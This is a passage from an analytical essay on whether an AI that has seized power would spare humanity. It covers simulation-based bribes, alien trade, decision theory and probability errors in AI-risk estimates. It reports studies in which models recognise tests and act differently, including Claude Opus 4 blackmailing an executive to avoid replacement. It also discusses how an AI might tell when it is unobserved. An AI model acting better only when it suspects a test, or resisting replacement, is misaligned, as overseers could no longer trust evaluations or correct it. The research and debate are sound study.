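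Suppose the AI gives probability p to being in one of these simulations and otherwise assumes that its world is real. If it spares people, it gains ten planets in the first case and gives up one, the Earth, in the second. For an AI that simply wants as many planets as possible, sparing people is worthwhile if:

10p > 1 − p

This means that p must be above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. More generally, if sparing people costs the AI c and the reward is k, p must be above:

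c ÷ (c + k)

With a reward of 100 planets, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Nelson's threshold was even lower because his simulated AI stood to lose everything it valued. But Matolcsi's reward addresses one of Nelson's worries, because the planets are real and an AI that cares only about the real universe would still want them.

Leaving the Earth habitable could delay the AI's expansion into space, so the AI might give up much more than one planet. Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth of what the AI could reach, and thinks people could offer a ten-millionth as a reward. The reward is again ten times the loss, so the threshold is still 9 per cent. His figure for the loss assumes that the nearest rival aliens are at least 100 million light years away. If the AI could spread only that far, the 3 ÷ R rule would make the loss three times as large and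 raise the threshold to 23 per cent, unless people increased the reward.

The AI would get the full reward only if people stayed alive and free on Earth. Matolcsi would give it two planets for letting some free human population survive permanently, or for running copies of everyone in a virtual world if the copies were conscious. He would also reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed during the takeover, but he doesn't expect this to prevent much violence. Losing half of ten planets hardly matters to an AI if killing four billion people makes it even slightly more likely to win a universe.

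### Seventy-five coincidences

Nate Soares had already argued that people couldn't trick a superintelligence with simulations. He said they couldn't run convincing ones with today's technology, and they couldn't get half the universe by offering less than half in return. Matolcsi accepts both points. In his proposal, people would run the simulations much later and offer the AI ten planets in exchange for one.

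Soares's more serious objection is that there may be hardly any survivors to reward an AI for sparing people. Somebody who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of building AI safely is describing their own uncertainty, which doesn't mean that people succeed in 20 per cent of the branches of history that start from today. The outcome may already be nearly settled, even if nobody knows which way. If success would take 75 coincidences, each with even odds, people succeed in only 1 branch in 2 to the 75th power, or about 1 in 38 billion trillion. Even if those survivors gave away everything they had, they couldn't secure a single star for everyone else.

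A successful civilisation could make up for being rare by running more simulations. If people succeed in 1 branch in 1,000 and run a million simulations in each, simulated AIs outnumber real ones by about 1,000 to 1. But Soares replied that this makes no difference to an AI that wants paperclips and doesn't mind which branch they are in. It would compare the total reward with the total loss. If people succeed in a fraction q of branches and pay P in each, and sparing people costs an AI c, the AI gains by sparing them only if:

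qP > (1 − q)c

The number of simulations has disappeared from the calculation, and only the payment matters.

| Branches in which people succeed | Payment needed if the AI loses one planet | Payment needed if it loses a hundred-millionth of the universe |
|---|---|---|
| Half | More than 1 planet | More than a hundred-millionth of the universe |
| 1 in 100 | More than 99 planets | About a millionth |
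| 1 in a million | About a million planets | About 1 per cent |
| 1 in 100 million | About 100 million planets | All of it |
| 1 in 38 billion trillion | About 38 billion trillion planets | More than there is |

The plan therefore doesn't need people to have a good chance, but it fails if they have almost none.

Matolcsi answered that the successful people need not descend from today's population. They could come from a history that separated from ours 200 years ago, as long as they were similar enough to have the same idea. Soares agreed that going back even 50 years would probably be enough, because tiny random events change who is born. But he argued that people whose history separated from ours last year would care about us most, because they would be nearly the same people, and they would almost certainly be doomed if we were. People whose history separated from ours long ago would have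 a better chance of surviving, but they would also have far more doomed populations to rescue, most of them strangers.

Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt also argued that Soares's figure didn't fit his choice of career. If one safety researcher's work reduces the risk of disaster by just 1 in 10 billion, the outcome must differ between branches at least that often, because whether that researcher was ever born depended on chance. That is far more often than 1 in 38 billion trillion. Soares replied that he works on the problem because he doesn't know whether humanity is doomed, and his work matters only if it isn't. He later explained that he chose 75 because it is roughly the point where survivors could no longer buy a star, and that he didn't mean it as an estimate of the odds.

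His reply is consistent, but it means the objection applies only if humanity is already doomed. An AI that had just taken over would need strong evidence of that before it could ignore the offer. Seeing one civilisation fail would not show that success was rarer than 1 in 100 million.

### Would anyone pay?

Soares also doubted that survivors could work out what to offer. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and people who had avoided building either would have to guess which had killed their counterparts elsewhere. One commenter calculated that if it took 100 bits of information to describe an AI's goals, there would be far too many possible AIs for any civilisation to pay. (Two to the 100th power is about 10³⁰.)

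Matolcsi replied that no single civilisation has to reward every AI. Each civilisation could use a quantum coin to pick one AI at random, simulate how people would come to build it, and reward only that one. An AI that arises in 1 out of 10³⁰ branches would then be rewarded in 1 out of 10³⁰ successful branches, so every AI's expected reward would stay in proportion to its expected loss.

Soares thought the deal would work only if the survivors' guesses matched the AIs that really arise, and he expected most of their guesses to be wrong. Matolcsi offered him a bet, and Soares changed his mind while they were settling the terms. Simulators wouldn't have to guess if they found real aliens who were about to build a dangerous AI and used them as the sample. If an AI couldn't tell whether it was real or invented by the survivors, it would gain by accepting the deal in either case.

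Survivors might still prefer to spend their resources on something else. Soares guessed that one big universe full of good lives would be worth more than two small ones. Matolcsi answered that survivors don't all have to agree. If the eight billion people now alive each received an equal share of the universe, 80 of them could provide a hundred-millionth of it. He said he would be one of them, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

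But once Matolcsi and his friends were safe, he might no longer see the point of keeping his promise. One commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend all the money he earns as an adult on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter replied that a rich adult hardly notices such a sum, whereas a future person who saw equal value in every extra planet would notice the loss. After the discussion, Matolcsi promised only that he would support the scheme if nobody found a serious new objection. The plan can still work with a weaker promise, because survivors can double the reward if the AI thinks there is only an even chance that they will deliver it.

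Other commenters asked why survivors would reward an AI in another branch for keeping people alive when they could more simply create another Earth in their own. This is a good objection for someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist. But Matolcsi wants to save the particular people whose world has gone wrong, and a new Earth wouldn't do that. His plan therefore relies on survivors who share his view and are willing to simulate worlds in which people may suffer. To avoid that suffering, he would prefer to replace the simulated humans with actors or unconscious imitations. If that let the AI detect the simulation, he would offer the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed.

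### Finding out first

An AI that learned it was in the real world would no longer fear failing a test. As it spreads through space, it will grow more confident that its world is real, because simulators would have to fake more and more of the universe. Matolcsi therefore insists that the AI bind itself early, and he hopes it will have made itself unable to harm people before it gains that confidence.

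But the AI may find it hard to bind itself, because the commitment would have to survive every later improvement it made to its own mind. It would need to solve much the same alignment problem that its makers had failed to solve. Matolcsi would give the AI as long as it needs, and points out that it would want to solve the problem anyway before building cleverer successors. Still, an AI that couldn't solve the problem without first becoming much cleverer couldn't follow his rules. It might keep people alive while it worked out where it was, then kill them once it knew.

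A misaligned AI could also run simulations of its own. One commenter imagined an AI that had taken over the universe and wanted its younger self to pursue its goals without worrying about people. It could create many simulated young AIs and reward those that ignored human simulators. If AIs win in 99 branches out of 100, they have 99 times the resources people have for this. Matolcsi answered that most of the resources go to the rewards, and that an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one planet to gain one. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, so they could offer larger rewards than the AI would.

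### Aliens as buyers and insurers

Soares's concession led him to a simpler version of the plan. If powerful aliens are close enough to find an AI that has just taken over, they don't need a simulation, because they can offer to buy the people from it. An AI that expected such offers would have a reason to keep people, or at least good records of them.

Bostrom's earlier paper, *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), also uses aliens, but with a different mechanism. It suggests giving an AI a second goal in case its main one turns out badly. The AI would want distant AIs to make a "cookie", which is some small object such as a particular data file. Alien AIs could make one easily, but our AI couldn't make it for them. They could therefore trade cookies for influence over how our AI behaves, and some might use that influence to help people.

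If U₁ is how well the AI does at its main goal, and U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie, its overall score is roughly:

U₁ × (1 + 0.1 × U₂)

Suppose our AI wants paperclips and controls 100 billion galaxies. Persuading another 1 per cent of alien AIs to make cookies would raise its score by a thousandth, so it should be willing to give up to 100 million galaxies. (Bostrom says a billion, which seems to be a slip.) Bostrom then assumes that the aliens capture only 1 per cent of what the AI would give up, that only 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry only 1 per cent of the weight in their decisions. People would still get 100 galaxies, or 1,000 by his count.

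This depends on the AI's makers successfully adding the second goal, which might be easier than teaching an AI human values but would have to happen before the AI took over. Bostrom accepts that without this goal, a paperclip maximizer might see no benefit in such trades. For instance, it might value only the paperclips it had made itself and dismiss far-fetched ideas about its situation. Trade could also fail if other AIs were already trading for the same cookies, since ours could then get them without giving anything in return.

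In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could in effect insure one another. Suppose three planets each have an even chance of losing control to an AI. All three resolve that any planet that keeps control will give a thousandth of its resources to the AIs on the others in exchange for sparing the people there. People then die only if all three planets lose control. If the outcomes are independent, each planet's risk falls from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Greenblatt thought a small share of resources could achieve a lot. If evolved species controlled 1 per cent of the universe's resources and spent a millionth of them on rescuing others, that would be a hundred-millionth of the total.

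Soares compared humanity to a heavy smoker with a large tumour who asks to join a health insurance scheme. Civilisations that already know they were competent, he argued, have no reason to insure the rest. Greenblatt replied that they should keep to the deal they would have wanted before they knew. Soares also thought failures might have a common cause. If alignment is too hard for any civilisation like ours, they all fail and the insurance is worthless. Much of his expectation of doom came from that possibility. The insurance argument is therefore strong only if civilisations fail for separate reasons, such as bad politics or bad luck.

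Aliens might also rescue people out of kindness or for purposes of their own. Soares thinks this is more likely than a contract, and expects the result to be "weird rather than nice". The buyers might want scans of people's brains rather than a living population, or want to change people to suit alien tastes. They might also prefer to recreate a dead civilisation in a simulation, without paying the AI that killed it. Of these offers, Matolcsi's comes closest to sparing humanity, because its reward is for a free population on Earth.

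### Which decision theory?

Whether these offers would influence an AI depends on how it makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action whose effects it expects to be best. Such an AI might accept Matolcsi's deal because, if it is in the simulation, sparing people will cause it to receive the planets. Running more simulations would make it more likely to accept, by raising the chance that it is in one. But it would reject a trade with a civilisation it can't affect, however accurately that civilisation could predict its behaviour.

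Other theories allow for such trades. In a standard example, a man dying in the desert meets a driver who will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. If he decides only by the effects of his actions, he won't pay, and the driver predicts this and leaves him to die. Under updateless decision theory, he follows the policy he would have chosen before he knew how things would turn out, which is to pay, so the driver saves him.

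An updateless AI could spare people for the same reason even if it knew that its world was real. AIs that follow this policy get more planets across all branches than AIs that don't. Such an AI wouldn't need to bind itself before finding out where it was, but the number of simulations would make no difference to it. It would also have to predict fairly well whether survivors in other branches would give planets in return. Greenblatt pointed out that a young AI may be bad at predicting this during the takeover, when it would have to give up the most to spare people.

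Matolcsi doesn't want to assume that the first AI that takes over will be an ideal reasoner of either kind, and thinks running real simulations would persuade more kinds of AI than a theoretical trade would. Greenblatt answered that an AI so easily influenced by the number of its copies would be an easy target for everyone else who can run simulations. These others might give it different instructions, including some that reward it for killing people.

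Soares objected that an AI that cares equally about all its copies should treat the offer as a threat. Such an AI would be better off if nobody created thousands of copies of it and confined most of them to a server, and sensible agents don't give in to threats, because giving in encourages people to make them. This objection was strong against Nelson's plan, which relied on switching the AI off, but it is weaker against Matolcsi, who doesn't punish AIs that refuse and wants every AI he creates to be glad it exists.

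An AI might also ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi acknowledges that some shrewd politicians would never give up anything real for the sake of imaginary simulators, and an AI could be like them. This may be the most likely way for the plan to fail. Many people have read Bostrom's argument and gone on living as before, including some who think it is sound. An AI trained on human writing could easily pick up the same habit.

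### Models that suspect a test

Current models often suspect they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models material from both tests and ordinary use. Given one example of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, notes that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart.

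Models also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the cases in which it said the situation was real, but in only 7 per cent of those in which it said the situation was a test. The cases that seemed real might have differed in other ways that explain the gap. But *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, found evidence that the awareness itself affects behaviour. Models secretly broke rules less often when they were more aware of a possible test, and more often when they were less aware.

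These experiments mainly support the claim that models behave better in tests they recognise. Nelson and Matolcsi's plans also need an AI to behave well when it thinks an observer is merely possible. With a reward of ten planets, it should spare people even if it is 90 per cent sure that its world is real. The blackmail results are evidence against this. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more than half the time when it said its situation was real, so if it still had some doubt, that doubt didn't stop it in those cases.

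These experiments are still a poor guide to how an AI that has taken over would behave. Nobody had offered the models a reward for behaving well in a test, and they may have had no stable goals that a reward could serve. A better experiment would give models different chances of being in a test, say 1, 10 and 50 per cent, and a reward for passing. If their behaviour improved much at 10 per cent, that would be evidence of the caution Matolcsi's argument needs. If it improved only when a test was almost certain, his threshold would mean little in practice, even if his arithmetic is sound.

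An AI that is very good at recognising tests will also be more confident when it decides that it isn't in one. Matolcsi's simulators are supposed to disguise their tests far better than today's testers do, but they can only influence the AI if it believes they could fool it. An AI that has learned to spot the flaws in human tests may take the absence of flaws as proof that its world is real.

An AI's suspicion that it is being tested might do more to prevent a takeover than to protect people after one. Developers' current tests are meant to catch AIs that seize power, so an AI that expected a test would have a reason not to try. As with kindness, the AIs that took over anyway would tend to be those that suspicion hadn't restrained, because they either believed nobody was watching or didn't care.

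## Errors in multiplying stages and in adding alternatives

Kindness, usefulness and unseen observers might each give people some chance of surviving an AI takeover. To estimate the overall chance, we have to divide the question into parts, assign each part a probability and combine the results. Optimists and pessimists can both do this in ways that nearly guarantee the answer they started with. The standard example of this error is a forecast about an American election.

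### Trump's six hurdles

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the collecting of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best an even chance at each stage, and six even chances multiplied together come to about 1.6 per cent.

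By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Two remained, each with a 50 per cent chance, so Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance that he would win the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 74 per cent.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the case to criticize a style of argument in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny result. He thinks people who do this usually make three errors.

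One error in multiplying stages is to give a later stage the probability it seemed to have at the start, instead of its probability if the earlier stages go well. Roy Meadow made this error at Sally Clark's trial when he gave the second cot death the same probability as the first.

Even a loose link between the stages can make a large difference. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he looked, with a 95 per cent chance of passing each stage. Otherwise, his chance at each was 45 per cent. His overall chance of passing any one stage is then 50 per cent, as Silver estimated. But his chance of passing all six is 8 per cent, five times the result of multiplying the six 50 per cent chances together. If he passes the first four, his chance of passing the last two is 68 per cent.

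Another error is to overlook alternative routes, so that a stage looks necessary when it isn't. Arbital points out that Trump never had to face Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the convention, because he had collected so many delegates. Family trees are a more extreme example. Your birth was extremely improbable because it required all your particular ancestors to meet. But if they hadn't met, other people would have been born, and the Earth would have been just as full.

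The last error is giving stages probabilities that are too close to the middle. To match the markets in March, a forecaster needed to give Trump about 90 per cent for collecting the delegates and 80 per cent for then winning the convention. Yudkowsky observes that such figures sound overconfident, especially to people who have read about overconfidence. But a forecaster who never goes above 80 per cent for a step will give at most 11 per cent to any outcome described in ten steps, and someone who wants the outcome to look unlikely will be tempted to add more steps.

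One election can't show how common these errors are, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure in August might have been reasonable. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver said his main mistake was to present subjective odds as percentages without a statistical model behind them. He hadn't built one because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972, which leaves little data. By early January, before anyone had voted, he had already raised his estimate to 12 or 13 per cent. The election analyst Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, thought the data had long pointed to Trump and that Silver had gone beyond them. So the forecast may have failed partly because Silver gave the polls too little weight, a mistake he could have made without listing any stages. The gap between 25 and 74 per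 cent supports Yudkowsky better than the 2 per cent does, because it shows that Silver's figures for the last two stages were far too low for a candidate who had already passed four.

### Whether multiplying is a fallacy

For three events, the rule that Silver relied on is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The multiplication rule for probabilities is a theorem, so using it is not itself a mistake. Mistakes come from the probabilities people put into it, or from assuming that the outcome can't happen unless every stage does.

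Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him by listing everything that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his estimates were conditional, and that he had said so in a footnote. For example, his estimate of the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business was conditional on society not having collapsed first. He had also looked for alternative routes to revival, but the only serious one he saw was scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He put physical revival below 0.1 per cent because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He wasn't looking for extra stages to support scepticism, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign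 up.

Kaufman has the stronger case in this exchange, though he admits two weaknesses. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agrees that it is very hard to imagine having been surprised. One reader calculated from his figures that the chance of getting frozen and staying frozen was only about 3 per cent. If that did happen, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and respected industry, and then somebody would be much more likely to develop a way of reviving people. To allow for this properly, Kaufman would have had to reconsider each of roughly thirty estimates in the light of every plausible explanation for the earlier steps having succeeded.

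Kaufman also defends the method in general. Businesses use it to predict what share of people who see an offer will buy, by estimating how many drop out at each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. These are good reasons to reject Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way. But a business can count its customers at every step, and tournament forecasters soon learn whether they were right, while people who estimate what an AI would do after a takeover get no such correction.

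Another critic argued that anyone who multiplies six or more stages has at least a 90 per cent chance of badly underestimating the result. The critic supposed that a good forecaster has a 90 per cent chance of not setting the first probability too low, then 80 per cent for the next, then 70, 60, 55 and 50, since each is harder to judge than the last. Multiplying these gives an 8 per cent chance of setting none of the six too low. But this argument also multiplies six middling probabilities, so the same objection applies to it. It also leaves out an alternative way to reach a good answer, which is to set one stage too low and another too high.

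### The same error the other way round

The opposite mistake, sometimes called the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, is to list many ways something could happen and give each a slightly too high probability. If each of Turchin's forty or so arguments has a 5 per cent chance of working, and they are independent, humanity's chance of survival is 87 per cent. At 1 per cent each it is 33 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is 4 per cent. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand, and 5 per cent sounds modest for a weak argument. A long list and a habit of rounding up can therefore produce almost any answer.

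People seldom publish a sum like this. More often they call a case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave readers to imagine a large total.

People who argue that AI will spare humanity and people who argue that it won't can both multiply stages or add alternatives. Suppose an AI has taken over, and four people each break the question of whether humanity survives into five parts, which they treat as independent.

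| How the question is set out | Given to each part | Chance that people survive |
|---|---|---|
| People die only if all five steps happen | 70% | 83% |
| People survive if any of five routes works | 30% | 83% |
| People survive only if all five steps happen | 70% | 17% |
| People die if any of five causes operates | 30% | 17% |

None of these numbers looks extreme, but the answers differ widely. The first two rows agree because they make the same claim in different words. If an AI kills everyone only when it doesn't care about people, has no use for them and fears no observer, then people survive whenever it cares, has a use for them or fears an observer. Each route to survival is the failure of one condition for death, so a 70 per cent chance that the condition holds is a 30 per cent chance of that route. The multiple-stage fallacy and its reverse are therefore the same error, which looks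 like pessimism or optimism depending on which outcome the writer has divided up.

Whether to multiply stages or add alternatives depends on what the outcome requires. Estimating the chance that humanity survives an AI takeover probably takes both, because AIs need only one strong motive to spare people, but people must also survive any war between AIs. An estimate that only adds alternatives leaves out the war, and one that only multiplies stages treats every motive as necessary.

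In a fictional dialogue, one critic turned Yudkowsky's charge of the multiple-stage fallacy against pessimists like him. The pessimist says that perhaps two dozen things will change as AIs go from weaker than people to stronger, and that nobody could prepare for them all at the first attempt. The optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again. With a 95 per cent chance of handling each change, the chance of handling all 24 is only 29 per cent. To reach 90 per cent overall, each would need 99.6 per cent, which sounds absurdly confident. By the same reasoning, nobody could build a program that draws pictures people like, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Such programs exist because the problems weren't independent, and training that helped with one helped with the others.

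A reader answered that engineers had many attempts at making programs that draw, and that a bad picture did no harm. That is a good reason to worry more about each failure with a powerful AI, but it doesn't make the 24 problems independent. Another reader noted that earlier stages can also lower the odds of later ones. If developers notice and fix three problems in turn, they have shown that they tend to find problems after they occur. We should then be less confident that they will prevent a fourth, so conditioning on what has already happened doesn't always make the final number larger.

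### What people do with compound probabilities

Psychologists have tested how people judge such combinations, and their results seem at first to count against Yudkowsky. For *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. The participants overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

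*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes how people chose between bets on drawing red marbles from a bag. One bet was on drawing red once from a bag that was half red, which has a 50 per cent chance. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, replacing the marble each time, which has a 48 per cent chance. Most people preferred the seven draws. But most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10 per cent red, which has a 52 per cent chance. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the probability of one draw, 90 or 10 per cent, and don't adjust it enough.

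If so, readers who judge a long chain of steps by feel will overestimate its probability. Readers who judge Turchin's list by feel, starting from how weak each entry is, will underestimate the chance that at least one works. These errors are the opposite of what the two fallacies predict.

But Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the probability of each draw and had to judge the combined probability intuitively, whereas Silver and Kaufman guessed the separate probabilities and calculated the combined one. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) tested estimates of both kinds. In one experiment, 29 students in Basel watched samples of marbles from five boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind from one box, or given kinds from two boxes at once. Their estimates for pairs were on average 18 percentage points too high, and still 17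 points too high with more sampling. In a second experiment, the error shrank when people had a memory aid for the single probabilities.

Most of the students seemed to average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. If the lower one gets 80 per cent of the weight, chances of 50 and 80 per cent average to 56 per cent, when the right answer is 40 per cent.

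For single draws, the same students gave estimates too close to 50 per cent, as Yudkowsky would expect. When 95 per cent of the marbles in a box were solid-coloured, they put the chance of drawing one at about 82 per cent on average, and the chance of drawing a rare striped marble at about 25 per cent instead of 5. Some of this error may come from a few students who mixed up the boxes. Still, errors of that size compound even when the probabilities are combined correctly. Six stages at 95 per cent each have a 74 per cent chance of all happening, but at 82 per cent each the chance falls to 30 per cent. With ten independent routes at 5 per cent each, the chance that at least one works is 40 per cent, but it rises to 94 per cent if each is put at 25 per cent.

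People who guess the total directly tend to overestimate chains and underestimate lists, while people who guess the parts and calculate risk the opposite errors. Calculating is still better, because the parts are written down where others can dispute them. Direct guesses can be very poor. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked for the chance that three spinners would all stop on black. That chance can't be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner alone, but fewer than half of his subjects consistently followed this rule. Many misunderstood it however he put the question, including when he asked about a $100 lottery or the risk of illness from a toxic landfill.

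People also give too little weight to possibilities that a list leaves out. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault trees*, using diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. They asked experienced mechanics to estimate how many of 100 cars that wouldn't start had each kind of fault. Some mechanics saw a diagram with seven branches, including the battery, the ignition and "all other problems". Others saw it with three branches removed. The missing cases now belonged under "all other problems", but that branch grew only half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics did worse. Splitting a branch into two also made it seem more important.

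A later study, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), attributes much of the first effect to people failing to think of causes they haven't been shown. The letters to future AIs don't list an AI's reasons to kill people, so even a careful reader will probably give those reasons too little weight. Likewise, someone who reads only about the ways an AI could kill people is likely to give too little weight to whatever might stop it.

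*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, gives a general account of such effects. An event seems more probable when people see it "unpacked" into its parts. In one experiment, people put the chance that an American death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent. Others gave 18 per cent for cancer, 22 for heart attacks and 33 for other natural causes, a total of 73. Experts showed the same effect. Doctors at Stanford did so with a hypothetical patient, and men experienced in planning searches for missing people thought it more likely that somebody had left the search area after they had considered five ways it could have happened.

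Unpacking doesn't always mislead. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so the people who saw the longer list came closer to the truth. Unpacking can also make an event seem less likely. When other psychologists unpacked "natural causes" into improbable diseases, their subjects gave lower estimates. Turchin may therefore have made survival seem less likely to some readers by including the argument about sorting garbage.

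### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of AI risk that multiplies the probabilities of successive stages is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021). Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the estimate covers the period up to 2070. It covers takeover but not whether people would be spared afterwards.

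| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, highly capable AIs that plan and understand their own situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
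| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent, but small changes to the figures alter it a lot. If each of the first five were ten points higher, the product would be 12 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith conditions his estimates, so he avoids the simplest error. His figure does have a small problem with alternative routes. It leaves out, for instance, a future in which every AI does what its owner wants but people still lose control of the system that the AIs form together. One commentator considers such routes fairly unlikely and thinks correlation is the more serious problem. Carlsmith's reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. The commentator suspects that broad attitudes drive the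 estimates. For example, someone who thinks commercial incentives usually outweigh caution will give high figures both to the incentive to build such AIs and to their seeking power once in use. The commentator admits that this pattern is very weak evidence. It also concerns opinions, which may be correlated even if the events aren't.

The same commentator has a better argument. Suppose you bet against the market's price for Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer, each time for a different reason, and lose every time. You should then hesitate to bet against its price for Boeing, because you have learned that the market judges better than you do, even though you have learned nothing about Boeing itself. In the same way, a sceptic who doubted each of Carlsmith's first four premises, and then saw all four come true, should have less faith in their doubts about the fifth.

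Soares, one of the reviewers, arrived at about 77 per cent. He grouped several of the premises together instead of estimating all six separately. Like Yudkowsky, he warns that people treat optional stages as required and don't revise later estimates far enough. But these errors can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith. If all six premises were equally probable, each would be 96 per cent likely on Soares's total and 61 per cent on Carlsmith's. That gap is much larger than the error made by the students in Basel, who turned 95 per cent into 82. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about AI itself, above all about how hard it is to build one that won't seek power.

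The argument doesn't have to be divided into six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides it into claims that it describes as closely related to Carlsmith's but not identical. The total probability shouldn't depend on how the argument is divided. Carlsmith's figures for his third, fourth and fifth premises multiply to about 10 per cent. Someone who accepts all three figures, but would say 30 per cent if asked directly whether such AIs would disempower humanity, holds inconsistent opinions and has to revise one of them.

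### Checking an estimate

That comparison is useful for any estimate of whether people would be spared. The estimator writes down a figure for the whole question before dividing it up, then compares it with the calculated one. If the two figures differ widely, it makes sense to look for the part responsible before trusting either.

Anyone who has listed routes to survival can also check the estimate by rewriting it as a chain of steps leading to death. Somebody who gave each of ten independent routes a 25 per cent chance has also claimed that the AI will kill everyone only if ten separate things happen, each with a probability of 75 per cent. If those conditions seem too strict, either the routes aren't really alternatives or 25 per cent is too high.

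For each later stage, a forecaster can imagine that the earlier ones have already happened and write down the most likely reason why. For a list of alternative routes, the forecaster can imagine that the earlier routes have failed and write down the most likely reason for that. For example, if an AI turned out not to care about people at all, would it still be as likely to spare them out of respect for their property?

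Small probabilities are hard to judge without a comparison. Before giving an argument 5 per cent, an estimator can ask whether it would succeed with one AI in twenty or closer to one in a thousand. The estimator can then split one entry into two, or merge two similar ones, and recalculate. If the total changes much, the wording of the list is affecting the answer.

Finally, add a line for everything the list omits, including ways people might die whatever the AI wanted.

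## How far the published estimates depend on independence

Several people have made numerical estimates of what would happen to humanity after an AI takeover. The most detailed is in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, which give a 25 per cent chance of extinction and an expected death toll of about half of humanity. The death toll is an average over possible outcomes, so an even chance that everyone dies would give the same figure as a certainty that half do. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, but he writes out his steps, so readers can see where he relies on independence.

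### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough. This gives:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70 per cent. He also sees a 30 per cent chance of a large motive, one to which the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources. Such a motive would probably overcome whatever defeats a small one. Allowing for that lowers the 20 per cent to about 15, which makes the product 72 per cent. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which improves humanity's odds slightly more. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

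He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want people dead, or altered so much that it amounts to death | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

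The chance of extinction is 22.5 per cent if the three causes are independent, and about 23 per cent if no two can happen together. Greenblatt rounds this up to 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which brings the expected death toll to 51 per cent of people.

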